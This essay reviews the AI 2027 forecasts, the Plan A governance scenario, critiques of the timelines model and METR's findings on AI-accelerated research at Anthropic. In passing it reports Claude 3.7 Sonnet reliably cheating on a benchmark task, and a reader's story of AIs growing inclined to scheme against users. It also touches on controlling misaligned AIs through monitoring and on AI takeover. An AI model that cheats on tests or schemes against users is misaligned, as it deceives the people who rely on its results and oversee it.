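A reader of the announcement suggested that governments could destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. The reader estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AIs again. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world where nobody else had many.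 The proposal would at least improve Plan S as described, because a shutdown that let chipmakers keep improving their chips could end in a faster race than the one it stopped.

### Whether the ceiling could hold

Under Plan A, governments keep AIs at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. The LessWrong reader who debated Kokotajlo didn't believe governments could maintain this limit with millions of such AIs at work. Another reader thought the project had artificially delayed the takeover to make room for more plot.

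*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same authors, supports these readers. In it, superintelligence arrives four months after AIs surpass the best human AI researchers. In Plan A, AIs reach roughly that level and stay there for five years because governments stop them from doing the research, not because the research has become harder. The limit therefore depends on how well the governments' rules work.

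Those rules work partly by discouraging investment, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage. If every company has to publish its methods, a company that invents a better one gains little. But the group admits that some new methods will appear anyway, because studying alignment inevitably teaches people how to build better AI. One critic feared that somebody would eventually publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication instead.

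Another reader wrote a short story about how the ceiling might fail. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the technique has also made the AI smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America seem to have copied the technique. Weeks later, other tests suggest that the AIs may be getting more inclined to scheme against their users. The president, who also has a speech to give about the fish, would now have to threaten war over a disputed score.

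The story's author doubted that such rules could slow the invention of new methods by more than a factor of two. On *AI 2027*'s timing, a slowdown of that size would turn four months into eight, and restrictions on chips would have to account for the rest of the five years.

In their reply, the authors separate two questions. The first is whether people can control AIs at the level of top experts, using monitoring and other restrictions to prevent serious harm even if the AIs are misaligned. If not, the authors say, governments should stop at whatever lower level they can control. The second is whether alignment research would succeed within a couple of years at that level. If it didn't, the pause would have to last longer. The reader who had complained about the plot answered that AIs had already passed the controllable level before they learned to reason step by step.

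This reply makes Plan A more flexible but less attractive. Weaker AIs would be less useful for alignment research and would produce less of the growth that is supposed to keep voters and governments committed to the deal. *AI 2040* describes what happens if a high ceiling holds, but its authors haven't described a world that stops at a much lower one in nearly as much detail. *Plan A, by AI-2040* also discusses the worry that a race after the deal collapsed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A, but the reviewer isn't convinced that speed is a major cause of the risk.

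### Buterin's proposal for agreed triggers

In July 2026 Buterin returned to the argument with a long comment on *AI 2040*, which Zvi reproduces. He noted how differently the two sides expect AI to progress, and he criticised the plan's detractors. He said they call its authors naive about human cooperation but see nothing naive in assuming that superintelligence will turn out well by default, and don't seem to worry that it could concentrate power more than any treaty would. He thought this attitude made sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

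Buterin was unsure which side to take. He would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030. He called their plan naive, but every alternative "naive squared". He also credited them with addressing some of his earlier concerns, because Plan A requires openness about research and its threat to destroy computing capacity would apply to everyone, whereas other ways of stopping AI let a few powerful actors cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves.

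Buterin recommends defensive work for people who are equally unsure, because secure software, protection against pandemics and reliable food supplies are worth having in either world. Zvi agrees that this work is worthwhile, but doesn't think it would be enough if superintelligence arrived. Buterin accepts that it doesn't settle whether to slow AI down.

He suggested that detractors and people who are worried agree in advance on a list of events that would show something serious is happening. His possible examples were super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and attacks by killer drones. If enough of them happened within a set time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. Both sides could sign today, since only the worried expect the events to happen. Whichever side proved right would have a stronger claim to be heard.

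Zvi would love such a deal if it were credible, but he asks who would make it and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it. People have often rushed past what they once considered obvious red lines. Individuals can bind themselves on a small scale, as Marcus and Brundage did with their bet, but no one can sign for the AI companies, the American government and China together. A legislature could write triggers into law, but a later one could repeal them just when they began to cost money.

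The choice of triggers is also a problem. In *AI 2027*, the public gets its first really capable model in July 2027 and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December, which leaves little time for unemployment to reach 25%. Triggers based on what AIs can do inside the companies, such as the share of AI research they carry out, would give more warning. Critics would probably be less willing to sign those, because many of them expect AI to meet them without changing the world very much.

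## The statistical dispute over AI 2027's timeline model

In *AI 2027*, AI progress speeds up once an AI can take over the coding at an AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when that would happen, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time for METR. Critics examined this supplement more closely than any other.

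Under AI 2027's definition, a company has a superhuman coder only if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every research engineer it employs, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until AIs can do long enough tasks. The other estimates when AIs will match the best humans on a test of AI research, then adds time for everything the test leaves out. Both are simulations. The forecasters give a range for most inputs, and the computer draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of dates.

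### Extending the trend

Critics had accused the team of relying too much on straight lines on graphs. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the team replied that a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. These are the central values of the inputs, with horizons in working time:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
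| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

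Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He put the required horizon at ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and because METR timed competent people who were new to the code, not the best experts. His range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement takes about ten doublings, and getting to Lifland's takes about sixteen. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, Jurkovic's requirement is reached in December 2028 and Lifland's in the spring of 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the dates are August 2027 and the spring of 2028. Whether the doublings get shorter therefore matters more than which forecaster's requirement is used, although the two requirements differ by a factor of about 80.

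### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Suppose the first doubling takes a time d, and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction a. The second doubling takes d × (1 − a), the third takes d × (1 − a)^2, and the first n together take

d × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a.

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches d/a and never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a time of d/a, by the end of which the horizon is infinite.

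For example, if d is 4.5 months and a is 10%, the first ten doublings take about 29 months, and the entire infinite series takes 45. If every doubling took 4.5 months, only ten would fit in 45 months.

The curve becomes extremely steep near its end. With these numbers and a start of 15 minutes, the horizon is about five working years after 36 months and about nine million working years after 44. After month 45, the formula has no real-number solution. The simulation stops before then, when it reaches the horizon the forecaster chose.

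### How AIs speed up their own arrival

Both methods also assume that better AIs speed up AI research. The simulation first calculates how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace, then shortens that time to account for the growing speedup. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5, and Jurkovic expected a factor of 5.5. This multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half of AI progress, so a value of 3 doubles the overall pace.

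The multiplier has to rise somehow from its value in 2025, which was around 1.1. Lifland and Jurkovic meant only the part above 1, which is the AIs' contribution, to grow exponentially. On a path from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value would then be

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 = 1.87.

Their code instead let the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06.

Because of the bug, the simulation had AI progressing at about twice its normal pace halfway to the superhuman coder, instead of about 1.4 times. The authors disclosed the bug in December 2025 and said it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

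### A benchmark and the gaps after it

The method Lifland trusted more starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster. The forecasters used five of them, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, reliably cheated on it. People typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude scored about 0.6 when allowed to pick the best of many attempts. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours.

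Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted such a curve to past scores, which gave saturation in 2026. They then estimated how many months, at the pace of 2024, would separate an AI like that from a superhuman coder:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
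|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch roughly agreed with AI 2027's forecast of when AIs would saturate RE-Bench, but explained why an AI that had done so could still be very far from a superhuman coder. As the table shows, its forecasters were particularly worried about vague goals, where nobody scores the AI's work along the way.

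Randaly objected to the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, and that AIs which acquire the listed ones turn out to lack others. A commenter replied that with earlier benchmarks it had been clearer from the start that solving them would not be nearly enough, but accepted the warning because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. The last gap in the table allows for such surprises, but Lifland's estimate of five and a half months for it is short if Randaly is right.

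The two methods gave these median years for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets. The bottom row includes each forecaster's adjustments for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
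| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### titotal's critique: the grounds for the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. titotal claimed no expertise in AI but had read all of the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Lifland checked the draft for factual errors. titotal judged the model "pretty bad", mostly because of its structure rather than particular estimates.

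Most of the critique was about the superexponential curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal asked why the forecasters had chosen this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had given four arguments for superexponential growth.

AI 2027 had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, which would make the real trend steeper than the public one. titotal showed that this would make the real trend shallower. If older models sat unreleased for longer, the true interval between old and new models is longer than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower. The authors agreed and withdrew the argument.

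AI 2027's forecasters had also pointed out that AI time horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. titotal thought this was weak evidence for any particular curve, because it rests on few models and could reflect a single improvement in how companies train AIs to act on their own.

AI 2027's main argument here was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, since someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills needed for a longer one. titotal doubted this for people, and more so for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

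The remaining argument was that an AI better than people at everything should have no limit on the length of task it can do. In April, AI 2027's timelines forecast mentioned this only in a note and said it was unclear how much it showed about the next few years. titotal found the argument unconvincing, and later calculated in a comment that on this curve AIs would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks. Computing power and training data would hardly change in that time, and the model counts the AIs' help with research separately, so titotal asked what could cause such a jump.

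Lifland admitted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternatives less plausible. He felt that going from 100 to 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He may be right, but the forecast depends mostly on the range between an hour and a few months, where he considered the argument weaker.

### The starting horizon

Since d/a does not include the starting horizon, an AI's present ability has little effect on when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

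An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings behind Claude. With the illustrative numbers above, it would reach Jurkovic's requirement only 15 months after Claude, compared with more than 13 years after on a steady trend. The Reddit user's median did move to 2035, because in about half of the runs the doublings don't get shorter. The problem is therefore limited to the superexponential runs, in which they do, but those runs produce most of the early dates.

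Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons. He built this into the model in an update dated May 2025, which the team posted on its site in June. The update gave growth a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start, and the chance rose as horizons got longer. titotal still objected that the new version gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, and that the argument about difficulty was now the only support for it.

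### The fit with past data

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would have described the previous few years. The superexponential curve, with the AIs' help included, didn't match METR's measurements. The "exponential" curve matched only loosely, and with that help included it isn't exponential either. Lifland agreed that the team should have said so.

The backwards run also implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. titotal blamed the multiplier's formula. One reader objected that running it backwards made no sense, because researchers without useful AI work at their normal speed. Another suggested fixing the formula by letting only the AIs' contribution grow exponentially and keeping the human part constant.

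Lifland and Jurkovic said in December that they had meant to use the formula with that fix all along. In that formula, the multiplier falls to 1 as one goes back in time, but in the one they coded it falls towards zero. titotal had found a symptom of the bug six months before they disclosed it. Lifland replied at the time that he hadn't been able to look into this part of the critique and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

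Even a good fit would not have settled much. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when they met the two forecasters' requirements:

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
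|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecast's superexponential curve, with AIs helping | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress gradually accelerates, but not to infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

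titotal endorsed none of these. The exercise is a strong argument against treating the model's output as something the data imply. It is a weaker argument against short timelines, because three of the six curves meet Jurkovic's requirement by the middle of 2027.

### The published graph

The graph in *AI 2027* didn't come from the simulation. It assumed that each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. It also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes when METR's figure was 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose very short horizons would have made the fit look worse.

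Changing the reduction from 10% to 15% has a large effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months, in the middle of 2027. With the model's own central values, this happens at the end of 2028.

Lifland said he had chosen 15% to make the curve reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right date, as a crude substitute for modelling the AIs' help with research. He had planned to replace the curve with a real run of the model but ran out of time. Kokotajlo said that doing it properly would have been annoying and that the approximation had seemed good enough given the huge uncertainty. After titotal's questions, Lifland selected the simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the published curve was at the very edge of them.

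One reader called the graph deceptive. Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared versions of it with new models added, and Kokotajlo had said that one new result was consistent with the prediction. According to Lifland, those models would have been slightly above a correct curve, so the error didn't hide slow progress, but it meant people were comparing new models with a curve drawn to fit the scenario's timeline.

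### How the model handled uncertainty

The simulation drew most of its inputs from ranges but fixed two that titotal considered important. It always started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had wide error bars. It also assumed that each doubling of the horizon took exactly 10% less time than the last, although few numbers affect the forecast more. Lifland's update added uncertainty about the 10% figure, which delayed the median by only about a month. Most of the update's overall delay of 15 to 18 months came from better modelling of diminishing returns to research.

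A reader noticed that greater uncertainty could make the forecast sound more urgent. Suppose that nearly all the superexponential runs finish before nearly all the exponential ones. In Lifland's version, superexponential runs make up 45% of the total, so the overall median falls among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs. If he became less certain about the exponential runs and widened their ranges, the fastest of them would finish sooner, and the overall median would move earlier.

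A different weakness of the benchmark method was that its simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding both ranges in a table, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression. Lifland said the curve had informed the dates, and he defended adjusting it by judgement.

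The ceiling of the curve was also a guess. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* originally stated that changing the ceiling "doesn't change the forecast much", but the forecasters had only tried ceilings around 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, an AI would never reach the required 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off almost at once. Lifland was right to reject that result, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and AIs can obviously improve on 0.6. Still, it shows how little the data constrained the ceiling, and in December the forecasters added "within this range" to their claim.

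### What the authors conceded, and what they did not

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, since it was left over from a version they had built before METR published its trend. But they did not accept that the critique overturned their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland said the model still gave this outcome more than a 10% chance without any built-in superexponential growth, and the updated versions gave it about 25% to 40%.

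They also defended publishing the model, which they considered the least bad in existence. They said that leaving out factors nobody has measured would make a forecast worse, and challenged others to do better. A LessWrong reader replied that the model's technical details looked like free parameters adjusted to support the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

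In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for engaging with the forecast in detail, sharing the code and giving the authors time to respond. But he objected that titotal had dismissed the forecast as bogus before looking at it, and had investigated only because it was getting millions of views. He also complained that the opening and conclusion offered "vibes" to people who skipped the mathematics.

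A commenter thought Zvi was applying a double standard, because *AI 2027* had won its audience with a gripping story. Others answered that dozens or even hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication. But a member of the team said that almost none of those reviewers had looked at the timelines write-up, and that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms beforehand. The team member also said that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

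### Whether a flawed model can still guide action

titotal's deeper worry was that people were making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models". titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warned against actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast did.

Someone who works on AI governance replied on the EA Forum, admiring the critique and accepting its technical points but arguing that doing nothing is also a bet, based on an unstated model in which little changes. The writer had found examples of people acting on short timelines, such as saving less for a few years or delaying having children, and thought these seemed like reasonable hedges. The writer doubted that robust plans exist in policy, because someone who expects AGI within a few years should try to influence the present government, while someone who expects it in 30 years should build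 up expertise first, and a compromise may do badly in both cases. The writer conceded that overreacting might harm governance work more than underreacting.

This is a good argument for taking short timelines seriously, but it hardly depends on the model. As another reader pointed out to titotal, someone who is extremely uncertain already has to allow for superhuman coders in 2027. The model would add something if it showed that 2027 was much more likely than such a person would have guessed, but titotal had undermined that claim.

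### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods and the separate takeoff forecast with a single model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages and uses the same equations throughout.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model still extends METR's trend, but the horizon now depends on "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a company's supply of chips or staff grows more slowly, progress slows too. In the second stage, AIs develop research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until they match the best human researcher. In the third stage, they improve themselves without human help.

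For a superhuman coder, the new model with its central inputs gives a date about five years later than the old trend method with superexponential growth. The team attributed the difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AIs help less with research before they can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
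| Experiments need computing power, not only labour | 1 year |

The largest change corrects the old model's hidden assumption that new ideas never become harder to find. Under that assumption, AIs that permanently doubled the speed of research would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Another part of those two years comes from the faulty formula for the multiplier. The team said its views had changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

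The third stage again depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress would grow without limit in a finite time. In the new model, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long in the central case and the process slows down, though doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding can also produce a fast takeoff, but an explosion is no longer the default result.

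titotal's main objection survives. The new model still favours superexponential growth in time horizons, and its main justification is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. In April the authors had kept that argument in a note and hedged it. Users can now choose an exponential trend instead. When Kokotajlo did so and kept his other inputs, the automated coder arrived five years later.

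Kokotajlo listed further problems with METR's trend. Nobody knows whether the necessary horizon is one month or 100 years. METR timed more skilled people on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curves, a model can improve on some tasks and still get a lower measured horizon. He also feared that METR would be unable to measure horizons as they grew, a problem that had begun to appear by May 2026. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up real programmers, but there was no good data on that.

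A reader of the AI Futures Project blog thought the very long time horizons required were absurd. The reader argued that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does only ten years of it, so an AI that can reliably do ten-year tasks is already superhuman. This would be a good objection if METR's tasks were like real work, but Lifland thinks they are easier, so he required longer horizons. In April he had treated ten years on METR's tasks as equivalent to six months in a company. That conversion is another guess, and changing it can move the forecast by years.

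Lifland also chose a later date for his own forecast than the model produced, partly to allow for errors he hadn't found. He had done the same in April, when his overall median was 2030 and the benchmark method gave December 2028. By December he thought 2030 had been the better estimate.

### Did the scenario depend on the model?

A LessWrong user reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the simulation had not produced the story's dates. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong compared the timelines supplement to the rough calculation a blogger does halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. He thought almost nobody involved had got their beliefs from it.

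Kokotajlo talked to Lifland to reconstruct what had happened, and concluded that Habryka was closer to the truth than people who saw no connection, but had undersold the research. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median, which he based on arguments about training AIs to act independently and on "a very crude, handwavy version" of the benchmark method. Later work on the model helped move his median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the story if that work had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

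The model could therefore have contradicted the 2027 date, but this was unlikely, because the curve, the required horizon and most of the gaps were the authors' own judgements, and titotal had shown that reasonable-sounding choices could give almost any date. The model's agreement with the date added little to the case for 2027. The bug and the bad graph likewise do little to weaken the story's account of what happens after the superhuman coder arrives, but they do more to weaken the claim that the dates rested on detailed research.

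By December Kokotajlo was adjusting his beliefs to fit the model, which partly reversed their earlier relationship. He still felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away, but the new model's results conflicted with his intuition about where things were heading, and he mostly went with the model.

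## How the predictions have held up and what forecasters took from them

The team's past predictions are a better reason to trust or distrust it than its timeline model, which titotal showed could easily give other dates. Those predictions can now be checked against events for the five years covered by Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and about a year and a half of *AI 2027*.

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

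On the day *AI 2027* came out, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* "got it all right", then listed three exceptions. The first three rows below are those exceptions, and the next two are broader claims from the essay.

| Prediction | Date in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
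| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI-written propaganda becomes widespread | Throughout | Not by April 2025, in Alexander's judgement |
| Extreme hype about AI that seems to have common sense | 2023 | Roughly on time, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 |
| AI assistants come into their own | 2026 | Roughly on time, at least for programmers |

Two of Alexander's exceptions happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and only the propaganda did not appear. When Kokotajlo wrote, almost nobody except researchers and hobbyists had talked to an AI, and a language model needed careful prompting to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time.

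Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The essay is famous partly because its predictions held up, and anyone who picks a forecaster for a past success should expect the next forecast to do somewhat worse. Alexander seemed to expect this, and wrote that the team had no illusions about being as lucky again.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 on the AI Futures Project blog. They found that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

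Pace is the time a scenario takes to reach some level divided by the time it took in reality. The scenario's published curve for time horizons starts at 30 minutes in March 2025, and its first three doublings take 4, 3.4 and 2.9 months, so it reaches four hours after about 10.3 months. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours on METR's chart for 80% success in early 2026. If that took 12 months, the pace on this measure was 10.3/12, or about 86%.

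The answer depends heavily on the starting point. If it is METR's own figure of 15 minutes, the curve includes a fourth doubling and takes about 12.7 months, which would put the world slightly ahead of the scenario.

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project likewise predicted that the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, would arrive in 2028 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace.

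By August the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Events in the world explain only part of the change, because the team had dropped its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so the August figure came from a different list. The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began. That made the world look further behind on this measure, although part of the gap came from the team's earlier overestimate of the starting point.

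The descriptive predictions had mixed results. The team thought its account of coding automation in early 2026 had been very accurate. The best Chinese models also seemed to be about as far behind the American ones as predicted. But the team saw no sign that the Chinese government had brought its AI projects together and given priority to acquiring computing power, as it does in the chapter on mid-2026. The team also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen short of the predicted security level.

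Critics have reason to suspect lenient grading of the political and social predictions. The team's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which did not change in the survey it had chosen. The team then wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It also noted that security looked better if one counted only the protection of model weights. Both remarks may be true, but forecasters who can change the measure after seeing the result will rarely do badly. Benchmark scores leave less room for this. An outside grader with a list of questions fixed in advance would be more convincing than the team grading itself, however honest it is.

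### METR's report on Anthropic

Four METR researchers then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, studying data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated how much faster the company's AI was improving.

They estimated that, for well-specified tasks, progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. They relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

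METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research explained about 80% of it. Most of that help was AI assisting human researchers, and AI had so far done little work fully independently. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

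Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one co-author declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the project. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team and quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

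The size of the acceleration matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing research is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public report that the company had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted text. Her conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but wrong if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the investigators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

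Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Its researchers fitted several curves to past data and checked which best predicted data they had held back. They attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, so a faster trend doesn't necessarily mean that AIs are improving themselves. Soon after METR's report, OpenAI published more detailed data than Anthropic had. Mother Jones reported that, on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

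### How the critics' dates have done

Several sceptics also put dates on their expectations, most of which fall due in 2027. This is how they stood in November 2026.

| Forecast | Due | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ahofmann: no AGI | April 2027 | Right so far |
| Lunt: AI not meaningfully improving itself | End of 2027 | Wrong if METR is right about Anthropic |
| Lunt: wide agreement that language models have reached a plateau | End of 2027 | No sign of it |
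| Marcus: AI fails at least three of ten demanding tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

Some of the inaccurate forecasts came from people close to the debate who were not sceptical of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Zvi was surprised mainly by how many people were surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

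*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 and 2027, but allowed that growth might speed up instead. METR can no longer measure the longest horizons well enough to tell which has happened. Naam found in data from inside OpenAI that the length of real tasks the company's AIs could do grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would suggest, which favours the post's main prediction.

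Lunt also predicted that AI wouldn't make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. In November, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. If the proof survives checking, that prediction has failed a year early.

In a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published forecasts that are hard to reconcile with that prediction. The prediction hasn't failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor may be the only ones who get credit for it.

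### The authors' revised dates

The medians in this table are for more than one event. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone than an automated coder, and strong AGI is later still.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028, with 2027 the likeliest year | 2030 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
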